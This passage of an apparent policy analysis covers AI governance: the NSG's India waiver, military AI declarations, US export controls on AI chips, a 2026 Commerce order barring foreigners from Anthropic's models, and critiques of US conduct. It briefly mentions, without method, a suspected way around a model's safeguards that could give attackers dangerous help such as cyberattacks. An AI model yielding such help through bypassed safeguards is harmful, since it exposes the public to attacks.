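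The waiver's form supports the critics more strongly. The group exempted only India, when it could have written general criteria and let any state outside the treaty, including Pakistan and Israel, try to meet them. The arguments for the exemption were about India's promises and conduct, but the waiver created a new status that only India held.

India's promises were also difficult to enforce. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others wanted nuclear trade to end if India tested again, but India demanded a "clean" exemption, without such conditions. The final text provides only for consultations, and because the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, any member could block a cut-off. New Zealand declared that it expected the waiver to become void after a test, but that was its own interpretation. American law was firmer, requiring US nuclear trade to stop after a test unless the president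 intervened.

India kept to its moratorium in the years that followed, and the suppliers still had some leverage. They later revised their rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, and Indian opposition parties complained that this reversed the waiver, according to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*.

### Promises about military AI

Governments have attempted something similar for military AI, with weaker commitments. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Its ten measures are not legally binding. They include rigorous testing, clearly defined uses, systems that auditors can examine, and senior review of applications with serious consequences, according to a summary by Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. The Lieber Institute's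 *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that endorsing states also take on the work of getting their armed forces to adopt it.

As Wang reported for the South China Morning Post, 45 countries had joined the declaration by November 2023, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not China. By March 2024, 54 had joined, and the State Department hosted a first meeting where members planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped in 2025, after the change of administration in Washington. It does not report that the United States formally withdrew its endorsement, so the declaration appears to still exist as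 a text, but without an active sponsor.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began separately, as a project of the Netherlands and South Korea. Each summit produced a non-binding document for states to endorse.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
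| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

The totals for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The figure of 45 comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

China's main objection in 2024 was to language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control such decisions, so China cannot have objected to the principle in every form. The only explanation for 2026 is unofficial. A Chinese analyst named Jin, whose views appear in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, argues that China finds the term "responsible use" vague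 and suspects that the rules would preserve the lead of the Western countries that developed the technology first.

In October 2025, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. Explaining its vote in a statement quoted by Just Security, it warned of "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American forces. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 permits "any lawful use" of military AI, which is close to the wording that Anthropic refused to accept in its contracts.

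Only 35 of the 85 governments that went to A Coruña signed the declaration on the day. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that some governments were wary because they did not know how US-European relations would develop, and others because the text was more concrete than its predecessors. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Horowitz and Kahn add in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that countries find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose.

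Whether a state signed therefore reflects diplomatic calculation as much as military restraint. Pakistan endorsed the 2026 document, but India did not. Britain and France also signed, but the text left out an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state, including Britain and France, either voted against a UN resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command or abstained.

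Alliances do not explain states' positions in the talks on autonomous weapons either, which are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, record that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most states wanted to remove it so that the talks would also cover weapons that injure people or damage property. However, Israel and the United States gave initial support to a compromise to clarify the wording.

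An incident in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, showed why some of these promises matter. An intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the material.

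The account depends on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary in The Intercept, relies on the same reporting, so it is not independent confirmation. If the account is accurate, it concerns the Political Declaration directly, because one of the ten measures is to train staff to understand a system's limits and not to trust its output too readily. The United States had written that measure itself. Yet according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, intelligence experts told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying these tools' output. A last-minute human check did prevent the boarding. The press also exposed the mistake, as Rice would predict of a democracy, though only months later.

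### Choosing a holder that nobody can punish

These tests work, to the extent that they do, because other states keep some power over the state being judged. Suppliers could refuse to sell India uranium, an exporter can stop shipping ammunition, and a government that attacks a power grid risks sanctions or retaliation. A decisive lead in transformative AI would remove most of that power.

A cutoff date would be a poor way to choose which states may hold transformative AI. If governments agreed to recognise any state that had trained a system above a certain capability by the end of 2027, every government that might meet the deadline would have a reason to rush. Outsiders would also find a training run harder to date than a nuclear explosion, because it can take place in an ordinary data centre. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not a precedent for trusting one state alone either, because it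 recognised five nuclear-weapon states, several of them enemies able to deter one another.

Promises run into a commitment problem, in which the sides fail to agree because one of them cannot bind itself to keep its word once it is stronger. India's promise on testing was easier to believe because a test would have put its trade with the United States at risk. A state with a decisive lead would face no comparable loss for breaking its promise. The American reversal on military AI shows that a promise can lapse even without such a lead. Within a year of taking office, a new government had let work under the declaration stop and voted against a resolution its predecessor had supported. It broke no law, because none of these texts was binding.

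A state's conduct is better evidence of whether it is responsible, though bad conduct is more informative than good conduct. A government that attacks civilian infrastructure while others can retaliate is unlikely to show more restraint when they cannot. But a government with a clean record may have been principled or merely cautious. Judging states by their conduct could therefore rule out some with reasonable confidence, but it could not establish that the rest are responsible.

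Under the Arms Trade Treaty, exporting states assess each transfer and its intended use. This approach would suit AI better than a single verdict on each country. A supplier could sell computing power for medical research but refuse it for mass surveillance, and could reassess when the buyer's behaviour changed. This works only while the buyer depends on outside suppliers, because a state that designs its own models and makes its own chips doesn't need an exporter's approval.

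Inspection relies less on a state's good character. Verification lets other parties check that a holder keeps its promises. It does not punish a cheat, but it can warn others while they can still respond. India accepted inspectors at its civilian reactors but kept them out of its weapons sites. The principles agreed at A Coruña provide for no inspectors and only encourage states to share information on their oversight "where consistent with national security". A state approaching a decisive lead would have to open to inspectors the kind of military project that India kept closed, and do so before it had the lead, because afterwards nobody could force it to.

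## How export controls decide which countries get AI

Very few states can design and make their own advanced AI chips. The rest need an exporter's approval, which for the best chips means American approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and who may have one. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, its authority extends to advanced chips that foreign plants make with American technology or equipment, including Nvidia's chips from Taiwan. BIS's rules are therefore the nearest thing to an official ranking of who may have frontier AI, although BIS did not design them to judge which governments are responsible.

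### The country groups

The ranking starts from a table of country groups, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which dates from 1996. Generally, being in an A group makes exports to a country easier and being in a D group makes them harder. A country can be in several groups at once.

| Group | Stated criterion | Effect on advanced AI chips since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Takes part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, with three exceptions | Local chip designers can qualify as "authorized" |
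| A:5 | None | No licence needed for the destination, except on special terms for the United Arab Emirates |
| D:1 | National security concern | Licence needed, usually granted |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Licence needed, usually granted |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | Licence needed, usually refused |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Participation is a matter of fact, as is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's criterion of having tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applies its own judgement, and leaves Russia, Ukraine and Malta out of its Country Group A:1 although all three participate.

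Members of group A:5 get the most favourable treatment that the export regulations offer, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. Most are American allies, but the group also includes neutral Austria, Ireland and Switzerland. Albania, a NATO member, is in the less favoured group A:6. India has been in A:5 since 2018, although it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group seems to consist of countries that Washington regards as reliable partners in trade and defence.

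When it moved Venezuela into D:1, BIS (2019) described that group as a list of countries of national security concern. D:4 lists countries whose missile programmes concern the US government. In October 2023, BIS extended its chip licence requirements to places in these groups, such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), because it had seen Chinese organisations get restricted chips through third countries, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains. Neither group was designed for AI, but BIS was now using even the missile list as a rough list of places from which chips might reach China. It was trying to prevent diversion, in which an approved buyer passes controlled goods or computing power to a forbidden one.

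Country Group D:5 follows the State Department's arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All seven states that Washington used to call rogue are included, even Libya, which left the terrorism list two decades ago. The group also includes countries that aren't enemies, such as Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic, where the main fear is that weapons would feed violence inside the country. Pakistan is absent, as it was from the earlier list of rogue states.

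### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have ranked countries for access to AI chips. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* describes three tiers. The top tier of eighteen countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia, would have faced no restrictions. About 150 countries in the middle tier would have faced limits on how many chips they could import. The bottom tier, which included China, Russia and North Korea, would have faced an almost complete ban.

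Under the rule, Israel could import up to 50,000 chips over three years. A large cloud company from a top-tier country could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one country outside that tier. These limits were meant to keep most of the world's frontier AI in the United States and a few trusted countries, and to prevent any middle-tier country from getting enough chips to become a major source of diversion. The rule also put export controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it.

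Poland's place in the middle tier was hard to explain. It belongs to NATO and A:5, and BIS treated it as a most favoured partner for military goods but a doubtful one for AI chips. Globes described the middle tier as countries that did not regulate exports to China and allowed Chinese investment in critical infrastructure. That description fits Poland poorly, because Poland applies the European Union's export controls.

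The limits were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Days before, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which the Commerce Department called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The newspaper Globes credits pressure from Nvidia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and suggests that Gulf money in SoftBank, a partner in a large American data-centre project, may have helped. Globes is guessing about motive, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and allies. BIS did not formally rescind the rule, with its ranking of the world's countries, until November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement.

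### H200 sales to China

From October 2022, BIS reviewed applications to send high-end AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them. Since 15 January 2026, it has judged applications case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls this partial end of the presumption a significant change.

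The limit depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The new policy covers chips below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer flagship chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also sets conditions that the exporter must certify:

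- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and production for China will not take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer will screen its customers to keep out forbidden users, including those who connect remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

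If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, up to 200,000 could go to China. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year. The United States would also take a 25 per cent cut, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (2026).

BIS justified the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. This fits David Sacks's case for keeping Chinese AI on American chips. If Chinese companies would soon have equivalent chips anyway, the United States gives up little by selling the H200 and gains income and influence. If they would not, the sales relieve the shortage that BIS created in 2022. The first two conditions put American buyers first, but they do not limit what a Chinese buyer may do with the chips. A government would have no reason to sell these chips if it believed that they would help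 China gain a decisive lead and that China would abuse that lead.

BIS also treated the same company differently in different places. Under the January rule, a Chinese firm could get a case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, while the same chips faced a presumption of denial if they were going to that firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, repeated that companies with a parent in a D:5 country need a licence wherever they operate. The difference in treatment has some logic, since a direct sale let BIS attach its tests and conditions, which do not apply to a resale from abroad. The gap may have narrowed later. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the November policy as extending case-by-case review of lower-performance chips to companies headquartered in China.

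### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies could also use chips without owning them. BIS had long told companies that renting out computing power is not in itself an export, so a Chinese firm could train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips it could not import. In November 2026 BIS closed much of this gap by attaching a condition to the chips instead of to the rental. It said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits (BIS). BIS also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for a technical trade regulation.

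Since 19 November, an exporter anywhere has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips:

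12,000,000 ÷ 750 = 16,000 TPP per chip

The H100 calculates as fast as the H200, with a TPP of about 15,840, so the figure is closer to 758 chips. That is small by the standards of frontier AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened one data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. But running for three months at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 758 chips would still perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of what outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can therefore still train modest models and run finished ones for many customers.

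The rule covers several ways of getting around the threshold. Splitting chips between buildings that work as one system does not help, because linked sites are counted together. A Chinese company also cannot avoid the threshold by hiring a Swiss firm to train a model, because computing power used "for" a D:5 company counts too. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

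BIS also claimed that an older rule already covered data centres of any size where a D:5 company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power. It invited companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Those claims could expose companies to penalties for deals they had thought legal.

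The rule appears to leave some gaps. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and stay below half of each one's capacity. The rule also deliberately exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media, as long as they do not generate any content. BIS can also approve large rentals, because it reviews applications case by case.

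A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. None of the five is under an arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. The rule followed reports that the company Megaspeed had made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has proved this in court, but it is the kind of diversion that BIS was trying to prevent.

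According to National Law Review (2026), BIS judges applications for the five countries by American security and foreign policy interests, how well the country controls its own exports, and how much it helps BIS with enforcement. A country can do better on the last two by changing its conduct, which makes diversion risk a better criterion than most of the labels officials have used for dangerous states. But diversion risk covers only one kind of conduct, and a government could stop all chip smuggling while using its own chips to spy on its citizens.

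### Five countries under the same rules

Four of the five countries in the table below were in the same middle tier under the Diffusion Rule. Less than two years later, the United States treated each of them differently.

| Country | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rules since November 2026 | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Almost complete ban | Usually refused, but H200-class chips reviewed case by case | Embargo, relaxed partly for commerce |
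| Singapore | Limited imports | Licence needed, reviewed case by case | Diversion risk |
| Israel | Limited imports | No licence to import chips, but chip designers need approval | Group membership |
| UAE | Limited imports | No licence for the government and named companies | Military partnership and commerce |
| Poland | Limited imports | No licence to import chips | Alliance |

In Singapore, a data centre's access to advanced chips depends heavily on who owns it. A local company needs a licence. An American company does not, as long as the exporter sends BIS a monthly report of the buyer, the product and the quantity. The local subsidiary of a Chinese company would normally be refused a licence, at least for the newest chips. All three may be running identical data centres under the same Singaporean law. BIS might reasonably argue that American ownership lowers the risk, because it can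 punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local competitors, and an outsider cannot tell from the rule which reason mattered more.

The **UAE** moved in the other direction. BIS had treated it as a diversion risk since 2023, but on 10 July 2026 took it off the missile and chemical-weapons lists and added it to A:5. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the reasons. The UAE had been a "Major Defense Partner" since 2024 and had helped in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. It had also built up its own export controls, and BIS keeps an enforcement officer there.

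The promotion came with restrictions that no other member of A:5 faces. The UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, can import advanced AI chips without a licence, but a private company can do so only if BIS has approved it by name. BIS approved eight American companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and its affiliate Core42. The Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and they will have to apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Other companies need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant.

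BIS therefore took diversion in the UAE seriously, and a named list is a tighter control than a general permission. But Dubai and Singapore are both busy ports that offer smugglers similar opportunities, and Singapore's reputation for honest administration is at least as good as the UAE's. Diversion risk alone seems unlikely to explain why the UAE moved up and Singapore moved down within five months. The UAE's contributions to a war and to the American economy explain it better, and BIS openly cited both.

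**Israel** is on the D:4 missile list, but it also belongs to A:6, and the chip rule exempts D:4 countries that are in A:5 or A:6. Israeli data centres can therefore import advanced chips without a licence. Nvidia's partners plan to install more than 200,000 there by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

Israeli chip designers did less well. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS does not recognise, BIS now requires a licence wherever the chip is going. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through a front. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 country can avoid it by being "authorized". Israel is in neither group, so its designers must apply to BIS individually for "approved" status, and Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for those that did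 not already have it. No American official had accused Israel of passing these designs to China. BIS wrote an exception for Taiwan by name and could have done the same for Israel, one of the closest American partners in the Middle East. Most likely, BIS used existing lists for convenience, and this produced an odd result.

Poland needs no licence for advanced chips, and its chip designers can qualify as authorized. Katten notes that European data centres may continue to buy American hardware and run it for ordinary customers. A Polish data centre would still need permission to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. An allied country therefore has access to chips for its own use but would not have full control over who else may use them.

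The embargo restricts chip exports to China by default, but China has an exception for older chips for commercial reasons. The embargo still matters a great deal, because newer chips remain restricted. Iran and North Korea are on the same list and got no exception. China's conduct is no better than theirs, but it has a large market and might make competing chips.

In November 2026, the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, which is on the D:4 list. The Wall Street Journal reports that up to 200,000 will go to data centres owned by American companies and the rest to one owned by the Qatari state. A year earlier, the United States had approved only 35,000 each for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and before that it had blocked large sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China. In the Gulf, the United States tends to accept more risk when its own companies own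 the data centres and the buyer spends heavily.

None of these decisions depended on whether a country holds elections. Singapore and Brazil hold elections but need licences, while the army of the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, does not need one. The argument that democracies should lead in AI may still be right, but American export policy in 2026 did not follow it.

### Human rights as a ground for refusal

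China is in D:5 because the United States has had an arms embargo on it since 1989, when troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. China's status under the chip rules therefore comes, at least formally, from how its government treated its own people. The officials who wrote the chip controls gave other reasons, mainly China's military use of AI.

BIS has also restricted exports on human rights grounds. In October 2019 it put eight Chinese technology companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the AI company SenseTime, on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS cited the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. A year later, it said it would consider human rights when reviewing nearly all licence applications. Before that, it had done so mainly for "crime control" goods such as police equipment.

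The Entity List still affects sales of the H200, because an exporter must certify that a sale does not break the rules on forbidden users. That requirement covers Hikvision but not an unlisted cloud company that works for the same police forces. Whether a sale to that company goes ahead depends on how much weight officials choose to give human rights. BIS only has to consider them, whereas the Arms Trade Treaty sets a point at which an exporting country must refuse.

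Human rights had no visible part in the decision to promote the UAE. BIS's published reasons concern defence, trade, investment and export controls. The UAE had been accused of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a militia responsible for mass killings in Sudan's civil war. UN experts had called the accusations credible, though the UAE denies them. Approved Emirati recipients may now get goods under a licence exception, including some that BIS controls for crime-control reasons, the category in which human rights had traditionally counted most.

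One defence of this record is that export controls work best with a narrow purpose. If BIS refused chips to every government with a poor human rights record, some of those governments would buy from China, and the United States would lose the sale and its influence over how they use the chips. This is a serious argument as long as American chips are clearly better and buyers accept American conditions to get them. But BIS's published conditions for the UAE govern who receives the chips and do not limit surveillance by the government agencies that may now import them freely.

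### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls on chips treat country groups differently, in some detail, but the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 on Anthropic's models did not distinguish between them. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a citizen of Britain or Japan, both in group A:5, was in the same position as a citizen of Iran.

The order applied to people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department's main powers over exports come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The order's legal theory was open to question, because someone who types a request to Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights, and BIS had long accepted that using a computer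 remotely does not by itself export the computer.

If the government acted because someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, as Anthropic suspected, its security reason was stronger than the form of the order suggests. Anyone who learns a working method can use any account to get dangerous help, for instance with cyberattacks, and officials cannot know in the first few hours who has learned it. Anthropic could not quickly tell a German engineer from a foreign intelligence officer with a false address. A total ban can take effect at once, and the government can relax it when it knows more.

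But an American criminal could have used the same method, and the order did not bar Americans. Nationality was a poor guide to who posed a risk, but the 2018 act gives the department power over exports, not over what Americans do at home. The ban therefore seems to reflect the department's legal powers more than the danger. If Anthropic was right that people could get the same capability elsewhere, the order placed a large burden on lawful users and denied attackers very little.

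The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for a group of American "trusted partners". As in the UAE, it trusted named organisations, but this time allied governments had to wait until it withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, eighteen days after the order.

Anyone who challenges such an order in court starts at a disadvantage, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the usual duty to consult the public first and from the ordinary procedure by which courts review agency decisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded the act or violated the Constitution. A partial precedent is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge to export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel in California agreed that the controls restricted free speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and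 the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Even a company with a good case may prefer to negotiate, because it can't sell its best product while the case is in court.

Allied governments had less bargaining power. The United States can't take back chips that have already arrived in Warsaw, only refuse to send more. But access to a model that runs on American servers can end in an evening, and whatever hospitals, banks or ministries have built on it would stop working. An ally that takes this risk seriously has reason to pay for its own models or to use ones whose weights are public, even if they are worse. Some of the public models will be Chinese, and American chip policy is meant to keep allies from turning to Chinese AI.

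The November rule did not clarify the position of allies. It deleted the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the only export category written for weights, and did not replace it with a new list of countries. A Polish company can look up whether it may import an H100, but there is no table showing whether it would keep access to the next American model after a similar scare.

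## Whether the conduct of rogue and responsible states has converged

The charge that the line between responsible and rogue states has blurred could mean three things: that the two groups now behave more alike, that the distinction never marked more than friendship with Washington, or that people in other countries now see less difference between them. Only a record of what governments did can settle the first claim. The second depends on whether officials applied the distinction consistently over decades, and the third depends on surveys. Evidence for one claim does little to prove another, because a government can lose its good reputation without behaving any worse.

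### The charge against the United States

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, argues in *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) that the United States under President Trump tries to gain more than the other side from every dealing. He defines a predatory hegemon as one that prefers a deal that harms its partner to one in which both gain but the partner gains more. Walt accepts that all great powers take advantage of their rivals, but finds it unusual that Washington now does the same to its allies. On 26 March 2026, four weeks into the American and Israeli war against Iran, he went further in a Foreign Policy essay, *The United States Has Become a Rogue State* (Walt, 2026). According to a summary in AlterNet's *How Trump turned America into a 'rogue state'*, he also blamed the incompetence of the officials in charge.

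Kagan (2026) made a similar charge the same month in *America Is Now a Rogue Superpower*, though he supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and has long defended American leadership. He argues that allies put up with American power for eighty years because Washington defended an order that kept them safe, and that it now exploits them and no longer protects them. During the Iran war, Trump lifted sanctions on Russian oil over the objections of Germany, Japan, Britain, France, Canada and the European Union. He also moved warships out of the western Pacific, where the United States would need them to defend Taiwan.

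Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, had predicted much of this. In *Rogue Superpower* (Beckley, 2020), he told readers not to expect the United States to resume its old role once Trump left office. In *The Age of American Unilateralism* (Beckley, 2025), he described a country "aggressive, powerful, and increasingly out for itself". His reasons are mostly structural, and he thinks Trump accelerated the change more than he designed it. Exports make up only 11 per cent of the American economy, against a world average of 30 per cent. The United States is the only great power whose workforce aged 25 to 49 is likely to grow throughout this century. Long-range weapons reduce its need for foreign bases, as automation and AI do for foreign labour.

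Walt and Beckley therefore disagree about whether the conduct comes from a particular government or from the state itself. If Walt is right that it reflects Trump's own approach, a later president could abandon much of it, whereas Beckley's account implies that any American government will be tempted to act this way as the country needs others less. Ageing and automation are too slow to explain an abrupt change in 2025, and President Biden faced the same trends while working closely with allies over Ukraine. But Beckley made his forecast before Trump's second term, which is some evidence for his view. Walt also concedes, in AlterNet's summary, that the next president's successor might be another Trump.

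The three critics use "rogue" for somewhat different offences. Much of Kagan's complaint is that the United States has let down its friends. That is alarming for Poles or Japanese people, but moving a warship breaks no rule that protects states in general, and Indonesians may not mind. A fair comparison needs tests that apply to every state. One is whether a state obeys the UN Charter, which forbids using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Two other reasonable tests are whether a state uses economic pressure to dictate other countries' internal affairs and whether it keeps its agreements.

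### What the United States did

#### Iran

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites near the end of a short war that Israel had started. The White House then said the sites "Have Been Obliterated", a claim that *The shape of the multipolar world is a little clearer* (Smith, 2026) calls obviously false. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, this time also targeting Iran's leaders. Trump said the aim was to remove imminent threats to Americans and keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

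Iran's nuclear programme was a serious danger. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, whereas power reactors generally use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent. Defenders of the war can also argue that the United States was joining a conflict already under way, since Iran and Israel had fired missiles at each other in 2024 and 2025. According to Kagan, Trump's supporters also argued that the war would "boost deterrence" by showing Russia and China the danger of confronting the United States. He replies that both already knew how strong the United States was, and that the war used up forces and air-defence missiles that Taiwan and Ukraine might need.

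The claim of an imminent threat to Americans is much weaker. Kagan reports that American intelligence did not expect Iran to have missiles that could reach the United States before 2035. The administration also had to explain why sites it had called obliterated were an urgent danger eight months later. On the public evidence, the war was closer to preventive war than to self-defence, and most readings of the Charter do not allow preventive war. The war also raised doubts about Washington's judgement. Brookings' *Has the US lost the Iran war?* (2026) reports that by May Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes.

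#### Venezuela

From September 2025 the US Navy attacked boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were smuggling drugs. On 3 January 2026 American forces struck Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Walt calls this a kidnapping. The administration called it a law-enforcement operation with military support, in line with its promise to dismantle what it described as "narco-terrorist networks all across the Western Hemisphere", in words quoted by Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*

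Maduro had a poor claim to the presidency. After the July 2024 election, the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed it had won by about two to one. American courts had also denied immunity to Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom US troops captured in 1990. These are good arguments for letting a court try Maduro, but they do not show that an army may seize him. If an indictment at home justified a raid abroad, Beijing could charge Taiwan's leaders and then send troops to seize them. Chinese police have already offered rewards for information about Taiwanese military officers. The drug charges are also a less convincing motive because Trump pardoned Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras and, as Walt notes, a convicted drug trafficker.

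#### Greenland

Trump wanted to annex Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, for security against Russia and China in the Arctic. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him. Danish military intelligence had warned a month earlier, in a report quoted by Walt, that Washington "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies". Defenders point out that the United States had offered to buy the island in 1946, that an offer to buy territory is lawful, and that the pressure made NATO take the Arctic more seriously. But a 1951 agreement with Denmark already lets American forces operate there, so ownership would add little to American defences.

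Trump dropped the tariff threat within days and said he would not use force. The episode still matters because the Charter forbids threats as well as attacks, but a withdrawn threat is much less serious than an annexation. Some accounts exaggerate, such as AlterNet's claim that the administration threatened to invade Canada. Trump spoke of using "economic force" to make Canada the 51st state.

#### Tariffs

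The administration generally defended its tariffs by saying that other countries had taken advantage of the United States. Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson quoted by Walt, said that the resulting trade deals were "leveling the playing field for our farmers and workers". Beckley gives a stronger reason for demanding more from allies, though he criticises Trump's methods. He argues that Western Europe, Canada and Japan cut military spending under American protection and became entangled with Chinese markets and Russian energy.

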